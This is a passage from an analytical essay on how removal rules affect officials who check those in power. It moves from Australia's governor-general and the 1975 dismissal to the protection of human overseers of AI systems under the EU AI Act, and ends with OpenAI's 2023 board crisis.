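Evans's example was Tasmania in 1989. The Liberal premier, Robin Gray, lost his majority at an election and wanted another election. The governor, Sir Phillip Bennett, refused, made Labor and the Greens put their agreement in writing, and commissioned the Labor leader to form a government. Evans argued that under a rule like section 62, Gray could have dismissed Bennett, found a more agreeable governor and obtained another election. But Gray had been entitled since 1986 to advise the Queen to remove Bennett. Bennett still did his job, which is good evidence for the value of delay.

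Another problem, raised by Malcolm McLelland, a former senior judge in New South Wales, was that removal under section 62 took effect without delivery, publication or notice to anyone (McLelland, in *Constitution Alteration (Establishment of Republic) 1999*). Evans worried that a prime minister might carry an undated notice or backdate one. Suppose a president dismissed the prime minister at one o'clock and the prime minister then produced a removal notice dated noon. If the date was genuine, the president had no power at one o'clock and the dismissal was void. Two people would claim to be in charge, with no public record of who had acted first.

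McLelland had no doubt that the drafters made removal take effect immediately so that a president could not prevent it by dismissing the prime minister first. If so, they had foreseen that each might try to remove the other first, and had chosen to favour the prime minister.

The House would have been a weak restraint in a crisis like 1975. It supported Whitlam throughout, so it would presumably have approved Kerr's removal. A president who warned Whitlam could have been removed immediately.

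The model did contain one useful protection. The longest-serving available state governor would have become acting president automatically, because the drafters thought it inappropriate for a prime minister to choose the replacement. But the prime minister could remove acting presidents in the same way, and Evans and McLelland both pointed out that he could work through the governors one by one. A prime minister who did this would look terrible, but he would only need to continue until he reached a governor willing to cooperate.

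The referendum failed, and Parliamentary Education Office's *Republic referendum* records that the model won no majority nationally or in any state. *When no Means No* (Webb, 2000) reports that Victoria came closest, with 49.84% in favour. Martyn Webb, a republican who campaigned against the model in Western Australia, objected partly because a president would face "instant dismissal by a Prime Minister without notice, appeal or reinstatement". Monarchists shared this objection. Crowned Republic's *The Second Referendum Model* recounts that they tried to have the removal rule mentioned in the ballot question, which referred only to the two-thirds vote for appointment.

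Many republicans voted no because they wanted to elect the president themselves, and many other voters were content with the Queen, so the result doesn't show what voters thought of section 62.

### Ireland, Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands

International IDEA's *Removal of Presidents* explains that constitutions that give a president a fixed term usually allow early removal only in exceptional cases, such as serious misbehaviour, corruption or breaches of the law. Ireland, which has a parliamentary system like Australia's, protects its president in much the same way. Under Article 12 of its constitution, either house of parliament may charge the president with "stated misbehaviour" if thirty of its members sign the proposal and two thirds support it. The other house then investigates, and two thirds of its members must find that the charge is true and that the misbehaviour makes the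 president unfit for office. The prime minister, the Taoiseach, cannot remove the president.

The Irish president has no general power to dismiss the Taoiseach. A Taoiseach who loses the support of the lower house must resign unless the president grants an election, and the president may refuse one. A Taoiseach with a majority therefore has little to fear from a president whom the government cannot remove.

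Removal is much easier in Papua New Guinea. The cabinet or an absolute majority of parliament can have the governor-general dismissed, although the monarch formally carries out the decision. In Solomon Islands, removal requires a vote of parliament on grounds of misbehaviour or inability to do the job. In both countries, parliament chooses the prime minister, and the governor-general's part in changing the government is largely to carry out parliament's decision.

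Australia is therefore unusual in giving its governor-general a very wide power of dismissal but almost no security of tenure. Giving the governor-general an Irish president's tenure without the limits on an Irish president's powers would create an arrangement that none of these three countries has.

### Secure tenure and the danger of overreach

Evans said that if Australia was to have an appointed president, only the two Houses of parliament should be able to remove one, and only for a stated cause, as with federal judges. If the Houses were not sitting, an independent parliamentary commission could suspend a president until they met. He also wanted a firm end to each term. Under the 1999 model, a president would have stayed in office until a successor was ready, so Evans feared that a prime minister could reward a compliant president by not arranging a replacement. The Taskforce replied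 that reappointment would need support from both sides of politics, which addresses the worry about second terms but not the possibility that a first term could continue indefinitely.

Under Evans's rule, Kerr could have warned Whitlam in September 1975 without fearing for his job. The opposition controlled the Senate, so the two Houses would never have agreed to remove him. Kerr would therefore have lost his stated reason for secrecy. Whitlam would have gained nothing by trying to act first, because he could not have removed Kerr on his own.

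The best argument against secure tenure is that it would also have protected Kerr after the dismissal. Whitlam had won an election eighteen months before, while Kerr was unelected and answered only to Whitlam, through the palace. Kirkpatrick argues that a governor-general who uses the power always has to pick a winner between politicians, and is not subject to any ordinary form of accountability, such as an election or responsibility to parliament. Recall is a crude substitute, but the only one. Without it, a governor-general who is vain, partisan or simply wrong can remove an elected government and stay in office.

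Ghulam Muhammad, Pakistan's governor-general, dissolved the country's assembly after it tried to restrain him. A rule that only the assembly could remove him would not have restrained him, because he could dissolve it.

The House of Representatives can correct a head of state's decision only if the head of state has not dissolved it. During the 1999 hearings, Senator Chris Schacht suggested that the House could test a president's decision on the floor the next day. He asked Jackson whether anything in the bill would prevent this, and Jackson said that, broadly speaking, nothing would. But in 1975 the House backed Whitlam within hours of his dismissal, and Kerr dissolved it anyway.

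Evans answered the general objection by pointing out that British prime ministers cannot dismiss the monarch, yet British democracy seems to work. Australian democracy also worked before anyone believed that a prime minister could have a governor-general removed. This is a fair answer to McGarvie, who called that power essential. It is a less convincing case for an irremovable president, because monarchs are restrained by how much they have to lose. A monarch who dismissed a popular government would put the throne at risk, for their children as well as themselves. A president in the last year of a single term would risk little beyond reputation, so secure tenure alone would not produce the same restraint.

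An elected president would be even harder to restrain. Jackson opposed direct election because it would create "a separate power base", especially if voters had chosen the president more recently than the government. A witness at a hearing of the Australian Senate (2004) likewise warned of "competing poles of power". The two-thirds vote in the 1999 model carries some of this risk too, because a president backed by both parties could claim wider support than a prime minister with a two-seat majority.

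Illness is another problem. Jackson imagined a president with dementia who "behaves very oddly", and complained that the 1999 model offered no option between removing him and putting up with him. Secure tenure would make this worse unless it came with a quick way to suspend the official, like the one Evans proposed. The commission with the power to suspend would then also need protection from the prime minister.

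Secure tenure removes one incentive to strike first, but it gives a prime minister more reason to appoint a docile governor-general, since a troublesome one could not be removed. Requiring the opposition to agree to the appointment would make this much harder. On balance, secure tenure is worth having only if the opposition shares in the appointment and the governor-general has a narrower power of dismissal than Kerr had.

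### McGarvie's council

Another approach keeps the prime minister's power of removal but slows its use. Under McGarvie's own model, which lost at the convention, a three-person Constitutional Council would have replaced the Queen and appointed and dismissed the head of state on the prime minister's advice. A 2004 speech published by the Parkes Foundation (2022) calls this possibly the most minimal republic on offer, because nothing else would have changed.

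The council's protection of a president would have depended on how quickly it acted. If its members asked for written advice and took a week to consider it, the president would have had much the same protection as a governor-general has now. If they regarded themselves as bound to sign at once, the model would have differed from section 62 only in requiring three more signatures. A prime minister could also have reached and pressured three people in Australia more easily than a monarch in London. McGarvie thought democracy required that the prime minister get his way in the end, so he probably did not want the council to stall for long.

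A fixed waiting period would avoid the guesswork. Suppose removal took effect ten days after the prime minister asked for it. A governor-general could then give three days' warning without losing office first, and a prime minister who asked for removal early would gain nothing, because the governor-general could still respond. The government would still be rid of a bad governor-general within a fortnight. But for those ten days, a governor-general who was abusing the office would keep the power to dismiss the government and would have a personal reason to use it.

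Ken Parish proposed that retired chief justices advise the monarch before a recall, to distinguish governors-general who should be removed from those who should not. In a reply to a reader on Club Troppo, he suggested that in a republic the former judges could decide on the removal themselves. A ruling on the merits is better than a delay, provided that people accept the judges as neutral. That would have been hard in 1975, when one chief justice had privately advised Kerr that he could dismiss Whitlam and the government's own lawyers doubted that he could. The advantage of Parish's plan is that the parties would agree on the procedure before they knew which of them it would help.

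### Davidson's code of practice

Written rules address a different source of fear, uncertainty about what the governor-general will do. The code of practice that Davidson proposed in 2025 is built around the Canadian political scientist Bruce Hicks's rule that a governor-general should use the reserve powers so that "as many options as possible will remain available to elected members of Parliament". Hicks developed the rule after Canada's 2008 dispute, when journalists kept asking him and other experts what the governor-general might do. He thought the speculation had made the crisis worse.

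Davidson would have parliament adopt the code, perhaps by a two-thirds majority, and have each governor-general commit to it publicly at the start of the term. The code could also require the governor-general to give written reasons for any use of the powers. It would not be law, and no court could enforce it. He prefers this to a constitutional amendment partly because Australians have approved only 8 of the 45 amendments put to them.

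Hicks's rule would have given Kerr a reason to wait, since the money had not yet run out and Whitlam was about to propose a half-Senate election. Kerr might have answered that waiting would also close off an option, an election before Christmas. Davidson is suitably cautious about the case and notes that supply disputes leave less time than most. The rule gives some guidance, but a governor-general determined to act could probably argue his way round it.

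Even so, a prime minister who trusts the code has less reason to fear being taken by surprise, and so less reason to remove the governor-general as a precaution. The code helps most in ordinary times and in mild disputes. Davidson expressly sets aside true constitutional crises, such as when politicians announce that they will defy the constitution. In such a crisis, a prime minister would be most tempted to seek a recall, and a governor-general who followed a rule to give notice would be exposed to one, with no protection from the code.

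Making the rules binding would bring in the courts. Under the 1999 bill, a president could use the reserve powers "in accordance with" the existing conventions. McLelland thought this turned the conventions into law without defining them. The Taskforce insisted that the bill left the courts' role unchanged. Evans predicted that the High Court would have to search British history to find out what the reserve powers were, and would find that nobody had ever agreed. Jackson added that conventions change, and that the duty to warn a prime minister before dismissal might still be developing. Freezing the rules on 1 January 2001, when the republic was due to begin, could have stopped that duty from developing further.

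A narrower written rule would be easier to apply. Davidson mentions a Constitutional Commission's 1988 proposal that a governor-general should be able to dismiss a prime minister only after the House had voted no confidence in the government. The proposal never reached a referendum. The rule would have made Whitlam's dismissal unlawful, and it comes close to giving parliament the whole decision.

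### Kirkpatrick's vote in parliament

Kirkpatrick would complete that step. He proposes that New Zealand's members of parliament elect the prime minister and that the governor-general formally appoint the winner. A prime minister would lose office when the House elected someone else. He takes the idea from a draft constitution by Geoffrey Palmer and Andrew Butler and from the Scottish Parliament, which votes on a first minister within 14 days of an election. New Zealand could introduce it with an ordinary act of parliament.

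This is the only one of the four remedies that takes away the governor-general's power to dismiss the prime minister. The prime minister then has no reason to remove the governor-general, who has no plan to dismiss him that needs hiding. It also fully answers the objection about elected authority, since only elected members could bring down a government.

Kirkpatrick's proposal would not have ended Australia's 1975 crisis, because Australia, unlike New Zealand, has a second chamber. The House would have kept re-electing Whitlam, and the Senate would have kept refusing supply. People who think the House alone should decide will accept leaving the two sides to fight until one gives way, but those who think a government without supply must face the voters will object that the proposal abolishes the only official who could force an election.

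His own New Zealand example also raises a difficulty for his argument. When Robert Muldoon refused to devalue the dollar in 1984, the currency crisis needed a response before the new House could meet and elect Muldoon's successor, so a parliamentary vote could not have resolved the impasse in time.

A prime minister can also create that situation deliberately, as Telavi did in Tuvalu and Timothy Harris did in St Kitts and Nevis. If parliament holds the power to dismiss, a threatened prime minister will act first to keep it from meeting. Kirkpatrick's reform therefore shifts the race to act first to parliament, unless the law also requires parliament to meet within a few days when enough members demand it.

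The remedies look different in two cases other than Kerr's. In Tuvalu, the prime minister was trying to escape a hostile majority, and in Papua New Guinea, the governor-general was abusing his position. The outcomes in the table are estimates.

| Rule | Tuvalu, 2013 | Papua New Guinea, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by signature, as in section 62 | Telavi removes Italeli before parliament can vote him out | Eri is gone the same day |
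| Removal only by parliament, for cause | Italeli is safe and can warn Telavi openly | Eri stays until parliament has heard the charge |
| Ten-day wait before removal | Italeli has time to act, as he did in practice | Eri is gone in ten days, but could cause more trouble first |
| Code of practice | Supports Italeli's decision to summon parliament | Little effect, since Eri was already ignoring a clear duty |
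| Parliament elects the prime minister | Telavi loses office once parliament votes, if someone can make it sit | Eri can still shield the minister unless his part in that becomes a formality too |

No single rule works best in both countries. Protection from removal that helps an official like Italeli also helps one like Eri, and the law has to be written before anyone knows which kind of official will hold the office.

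### Notice on both sides

McLelland proposed a bargain to address the race between a president and a prime minister to dismiss each other first. A president would have to give the prime minister at least 72 hours' notice before dismissing him. The prime minister could still remove the president at once, but only by a notice delivered, published or presented to parliament. If the House did not approve the removal within 30 days, the prime minister would lose office and could not return before the next election, unless he had already called one.

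McLelland's proposal would have ended surprise dismissals and secret removals, but also the president's power over any prime minister with a loyal House. A president who gave notice of a dismissal could be removed the same day. Neither side would need to race to remove the other, because the prime minister would prevail. McLelland accepted this, and said that ultimate control should rest with the prime minister.

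Schelling's example of partners with two padlocks suggests a fairer version, in which the notice protects both sides. The governor-general would have to give 72 hours' notice before dismissing the government, and the prime minister could not complete the governor-general's removal until some days after that notice expired. The delay would have to apply to every removal, because if it began only when the governor-general gave notice, a suspicious prime minister would remove him first.

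If removal takes time, someone must hold the power of dismissal in the meantime. A bad governor-general who keeps the power during the delay can use it, but if the power lapses, a bad prime minister can start the removal process to avoid being dismissed. Under McLelland's plan for acting presidents, the power would lapse. A prime minister who wanted to remove an acting president would have to ask the House, and the acting president would stay in office but could not dismiss the prime minister for 30 days. This would work well against a rogue acting president, but in 1975 the same rule would have let Whitlam prevent Kerr from dismissing him for the rest of the crisis by signing a form.

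A long delay before removal, with the power intact, is probably the better choice if the power is narrow, for example if it covers only a prime minister who has lost a vote in the House or refuses to let it meet. A governor-general could then do limited harm in the ten days, and the voters or the House could soon put it right. It is much harder to justify leaving an unelected official in place against the government's wishes, even for a fortnight, if the power is as wide as the one Kerr claimed and can be used against a government that still has its majority.

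## Can an AI operator remove the people assigned to stop its systems?

An AI operator can usually remove the people assigned to stop its systems. The European Union's AI Act will soon require an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign somebody with the authority to override or stop it. But the organisation employs that person, sets their duties and controls their login, and the Act has no rule against dismissing or reassigning them for using that authority.

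### The overseer as governor-general

The employee assigned to watch the system, here called the overseer, is in something like the governor-general's position. The operator, the company or agency that runs the system, is in the government's position only when its own conduct needs checking. If a hospital's scan-reading software starts missing brain haemorrhages, the hospital wants it stopped as much as the radiologist does. The overseer and the operator come into conflict when the operator would rather keep the system running because stopping it would be expensive or embarrassing.

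Whitlam needed the Queen to remove Kerr, but a manager who wants to remove an overseer often needs no approval from outside the organisation. Employment law can slow a dismissal with notice periods and hearings, but within minutes a manager can withdraw the login an overseer needs to stop a system, leaving the overseer employed but unable to stop it.

The overseer's power is also weaker. Whitlam could no longer seek Kerr's recall once Kerr had dismissed him, but when an overseer stops a system, the manager stays in charge and can restart it and reassign the overseer. Acting first therefore protects an overseer much less than it usually protected governors-general. But the operator risks losing some revenue rather than its existence, so it has less reason to remove an overseer as a precaution.

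### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the operator, which it calls the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the operator to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the operator has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national regulator.

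The overseer can stop the system, but the legal duty to suspend it falls on the organisation. Neither article provides a procedure for cases where the overseer and the organisation disagree.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. With some exceptions for police and border control, the operator may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If one of them refuses, removing that person doesn't help the operator until it finds a replacement who will confirm the match. By contrast, a system with a stop button runs unless somebody intervenes, so the operator benefits as soon as the overseer is gone.

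None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were running late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classifies by their use, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems already in use on those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

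### Does the Act protect the overseer's job?

Neither article prevents the operator from removing these people. Article 26 preserves the operator's freedom "to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. That freedom would normally include reassigning staff. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, and the requirement of competence, training, authority and support is unchanged.

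According to *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which gathers the views of industry professionals, the Act does not specify overseers' qualifications, independence or ethical responsibilities. This is right about independence but slightly unfair about qualifications, since Article 26 requires competence and training. Several of the professionals said overseers may have incentives to put business interests ahead of ethical concerns.

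A lawyer could still base an argument on the words "authority" and "support". If an operator reassigns every overseer who presses the stop button, the next one hardly seems to have authority to press it. A regulator might fine the operator for that, but a fine would not give the reassigned overseers their posts back, just as a judge's finding that Trump had broken the law did not restore the inspectors general he dismissed.

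Part of the problem is how the Act divides duties. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) similarly criticises its treatment of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Only the provider has a duty to help overseers stay aware of the bias, although the operator controls many of its causes, including how the organisation works and what motivates its staff. The operator also controls what happens to an overseer who resists the bias and overrides the machine.

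### The data protection officer

EU law already protects a comparable employee, the data protection officer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint one to advise on data protection law, monitor compliance and deal with the regulator. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

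This protection depends on the reason for the removal. An organisation may not remove an officer for objecting to a customer database, but the GDPR does not stop it from removing one for an unrelated reason, such as a reorganisation. An employer that wants to remove an officer for raising objections can usually arrange a reorganisation and give that as the reason.

German law closes most of that gap by requiring a just cause, meaning one that would justify dismissal without notice. In 2018 a German company, Leistritz, outsourced its data protection work and dismissed its officer, who was also its head of legal affairs. German courts held that a reorganisation was not a just cause. The case went to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in *Leistritz* (2022) that a country may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does, provided that the extra protection does not undermine the GDPR's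 aims. A country could not, for example, make an employer keep an officer who no longer had the skills for the job.

*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) was about an officer who lost the role but not his job. The chipmaker X-FAB removed its data protection officer at the request of the state data protection authority. He also chaired its works council, which represents employees, and the company argued that the two roles conflicted. The Court confirmed that a country may require just cause for this kind of removal too. It added that a conflict of interest may exist if an officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer would then be checking his own decisions. Germany's Federal Labour Court later upheld the removal.

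An AI overseer would need both kinds of protection, and probably the second more, since reassigning someone draws less attention. *X-FAB Dresden* also partly answers the worry that secure tenure keeps bad guardians in place. The officer had about as much protection as an employee can get, but the company could still remove him for a good reason.

But a data protection officer cannot stop a system. The officer can object and contact the regulator, while the organisation decides whether to carry on. EU law does not extend the officer's protection to the employee it empowers to stop a system.

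### Delivery apps and banks

The EU's Platform Work Directive combines the authority to override automated decisions with protection for the staff who hold it. It covers companies such as ride-hailing and food delivery services, whose software allocates work and may suspend workers' accounts. These companies must have staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee the software, "including for overriding automated decisions", as the law firm Ogletree quotes the Directive. Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) explains that Article 10 gives these staff special protection from adverse treatment, and Linklaters' *Platform Work Directive* specifically mentions dismissal. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into their own law.

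The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) notes that the platform safeguards apply only to people working for digital platforms. They therefore give specific protection to a delivery company employee who reinstates a courier suspended by software, but not to a bank employee who reverses software's refusal of a mortgage.

It is hard to find a principle behind this. The EU adopted the two laws within a few months of each other in 2024, so its legislators had clearly thought about protecting overseers and could have done so in both. They may get another chance with the Quality Jobs Act, which the European Commission was expected to propose in the last quarter of 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*. The act would cover AI at work, but the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists its aims as making automated decisions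 more transparent and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. The document does not mention people who override those decisions.

### Reporting a danger and stopping it

An overseer who cannot safely stop a system may still be able to report it. The AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Directive forbids retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and a transfer of duties, and a court can grant interim relief while a case goes on. A similar remedy kept Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve. According to eucrim, the protection did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026.

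Until the high-risk rules apply, an operator that ignores its overseer does not breach Article 26, so a report about that alone may fall outside the protection.

Reporting is also slow. Whistleblowers can use a Commission tool to send reports to its AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act. According to eucrim, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and aims to tell the whistleblower within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Feedback on what it has done may take three months, or six in exceptional cases. These times are reasonable for an investigation, but the system can keep running throughout.

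California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which is roughly what an overseer at such a company would do. The developer may not retaliate against them for disclosing a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk broadly means the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than a faulty hiring or loan system would cause.

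The employee can make the disclosure to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. SB 53 therefore makes it safer to warn the people in charge, which Kerr would not do. It gives less protection to an employee who shuts down a model. If the employee tells nobody, there is no disclosure for the law to protect. An employee who gives a warning first is protected for the warning, but the employer can say that it dismissed them for the shutdown. The employer would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which is a high standard, though an unauthorised shutdown of an expensive model might meet it.

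Neither law gives an employee authority to stop a system. If an employer has given that authority, whistleblower law protects it only indirectly, by protecting the employee's right to report what happened.

### Does research on oversight consider independence?

Much of the research on human oversight concerns whether people notice a machine's mistakes, which they often miss. Recent work draws on four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The overseer must be able to change what the system does or what follows from it (causal power), know enough to see when this is necessary (epistemic access), be in control of their own actions (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

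The threat of removal affects both an overseer's power to intervene and their intentions. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. A working stop button becomes a pseudo-option if a manager cancels the overseer's login when it is needed. An overseer who expects to lose their job for pressing the button also has a conflicting interest, which Sterz and colleagues count as a threat to fitting intentions. They suggest that even having to file a report after each override may deter overseers who doubt they can justify it. Fear of losing their job would presumably deter them more.

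Yet the sixteen factors that they list as helping or hindering oversight don't include job security, though they say the list is incomplete. They do list "independent thinking", but by that they mean making up one's own mind without being swayed by the machine's answer.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it. The organisational factors they describe are the work environment, time and resources, and clear responsibilities. They also allow for oversight spread across several organisations, which comes closest to independence. An operator's manager could not easily reassign an overseer who worked for another organisation, though the operator might be able to end its contract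 with that organisation.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on overseers' motivation. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Many participants who tried to check every answer found it ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the system reached its grades, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers. Nobody's job depended on the grades, so the workshops could not test what happens when finding a fault displeases an employer.

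The likely methods of enforcement may miss the problem too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test oversight. An auditor could use a checklist, checking for example whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure how often they catch errors and intervene when they should. The checklist is cheaper but may pass arrangements that don't work. Companies may offer even less evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

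Langer and colleagues do not discuss independence from the operator, but researchers could use their second approach to measure its effect. They could tell half the overseers that each stop will count against them in their next appraisal, and see whether that half intervenes less. The research on central banks suggests that it would, but a central banker's job is very different from checking loan decisions.

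*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) addresses this most directly, arguing that evaluators should check whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and "organizational protection" to exercise independent judgment. Without these, a record of human review may be poor evidence that the organisation could have stopped anything. The paper also recommends tying the criteria for halting or withdrawing a system to concrete failure thresholds. This would help an overseer at risk of removal, who could cite a number the operator had agreed to in advance instead of defending a personal judgment.

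### A stop at a lender

Suppose the high-risk rules are in force and a lender uses an AI system that handles 50 loan applications an hour, eight hours a day, and earns the lender €40,000 a day. The employee assigned to oversee it notices that it has begun to refuse almost every applicant over 60. Her manager's bonus depends on lending volume, and he controls her duties and her access to the system.

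An employee assigned to stop an AI system could first warn the manager who can remove her. He might agree to stop it, but he might also tell her to wait for the monthly review and cancel her login before she can do anything else. If she stops the system first, he finds out almost immediately. He restarts it and moves her to another team the same day, and her successor will know why she was moved.

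The lender may well have broken the law. Once she told it what she had found, it had reason to consider the system a risk and a duty to suspend it. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and these may record the stop and the restart. If she reports the breach, the Whistleblower Directive protects her from retaliation, though the lender will probably say it moved her for some other reason. The data protection officer can safely take up her complaint but cannot switch the system off. She may eventually get her post back through these routes, but the system is already running again on Tuesday.

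The manager could also be right. Perhaps the lender had just introduced a loan that people over 60 rarely qualify for, and they had all applied at once. A mistaken stop costs €40,000 a day. If the overseer could keep the system off for as long as she liked, the lender would make sure to appoint someone who would never turn it off.

Under a better arrangement, the lender's head of risk, who does not report to the manager, would have two days to decide whether to restart the system. Until then, the system would stay off and the overseer would keep her post and her login. The table compares the three outcomes over the first two days if the manager rejects a warning.

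| What happens | Applications the system handles in two days | Income lost or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| She warns, and the manager cancels her login | 800 | None |
| She stops the system, and the manager restarts it after two hours | 700 | €10,000 |
| She stops the system, and only the head of risk can restart it | None | €80,000 |

The head of risk now has a role somewhat like the monarch's but, unlike the monarch, can judge whether the overseer was right. The manager would also need the head of risk's consent to cancel the overseer's access at any other time. Otherwise, the manager could cancel it as soon as he suspected the overseer was about to use it.

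This arrangement protects the overseer from her manager but not from the lender, because the head of risk answers to the chief executive. If the chief executive wants the system back on, the overseer needs the decision to rest with someone the chief executive cannot remove.

The provider could require some of this. Article 26 requires the operator to follow the instructions for use, which can include oversight measures for it to carry out. A provider could specify that a system may restart after an emergency stop only with the approval of someone outside the business unit that profits from it. But providers want to sell their systems, and a lender choosing between two would probably prefer the one it could restart without that approval.

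## Have boards and safety committees been able to stop the AI companies they oversee?

The lender's overseer needed the final decision to rest with someone the chief executive could not remove. In most companies that can only be the board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can dismiss him. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both adopted unusual structures meant to let directors put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive once, in November 2023, and had to take him back within five days.

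### OpenAI, November 2023

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time. Its board chose its own members and owed its duty to a charitable mission rather than to investors. Two of the six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. The other four were much more secure in their positions than Kerr, because neither Altman nor the investors had any right to remove them.

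On Friday 17 November, four OpenAI directors dismissed Altman without warning in a video call. They were Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, was told minutes before the public. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors (O'Brien, 2023), but it gave no examples.

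Brockman left the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cites a report that three more people followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, she used the position to press for Altman's return. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, who threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

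On Monday Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. Only D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board kept its plans secret because Altman, if he had suspected anything, would have done all he could to undermine the board before it could act. Sutskever had written a long memo of complaints for the outside directors. He testified in 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that he had kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. Kerr had given much the same reason for not warning Whitlam.

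Their fear had some basis. Toner says that Altman had already tried to push her off the board over a paper she had co-written. If he had succeeded, the majority against him would have been three to two, and he would have kept his job if one of the three had changed their mind.

What Altman had done is more disputed. Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board removed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal and that they had given him no chance to answer their concerns. The directors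 who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, so it was not a neutral inquiry. But its finding of a breakdown of trust is compatible with Toner's complaint, which was largely that the board could not oversee what it did not know about.

The episode tested whether a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive works when he and his staff resist. Nobody was trying to stop a particular model.

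### Why Kerr's dismissal held

Kerr and OpenAI's directors both kept their plans secret and both acted first. The differences came afterwards.

| | Australia, 1975 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Fraser wanted the job and promised in writing to secure supply | Murati worked for Altman's return; Shear demanded evidence against him |
| What the new leader needed | Supply, which the Senate passed that afternoon | The staff, nearly all of whom threatened to leave |
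| Reasons given | A detailed public statement the same day | One general phrase |
| How it ended | Voters chose Fraser a month later | The directors gave way in five days |

Twomey's rule that the governor-general always wins assumes that enough people will work with the replacement. Kerr had arranged this in advance, but OpenAI's directors apparently had not. WilmerHale concluded that they had not expected to destabilise the company. If the Senate had refused supply to Fraser as well, Kerr would have had a dismissed prime minister, a hostile House and no money. OpenAI's board was in a position close to this on the Monday after it fired Sam Altman.

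The staff letter was a poor substitute for an election. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and they stood to lose a lot of money if the company fell apart. The board had also told them almost nothing about its reasons for firing Altman. The directors could have explained those reasons at any time over the weekend, since Altman already knew everything and secrecy no longer protected them from him.

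The outcome also weakens the case for relying on secure tenure. Nobody had the legal power to dismiss Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, but they still left the board because OpenAI could not function while they stayed.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

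In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company, including the right to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who police charities, could have gone to court to block the change, but agreed not to object in return for concessions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It still thought the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

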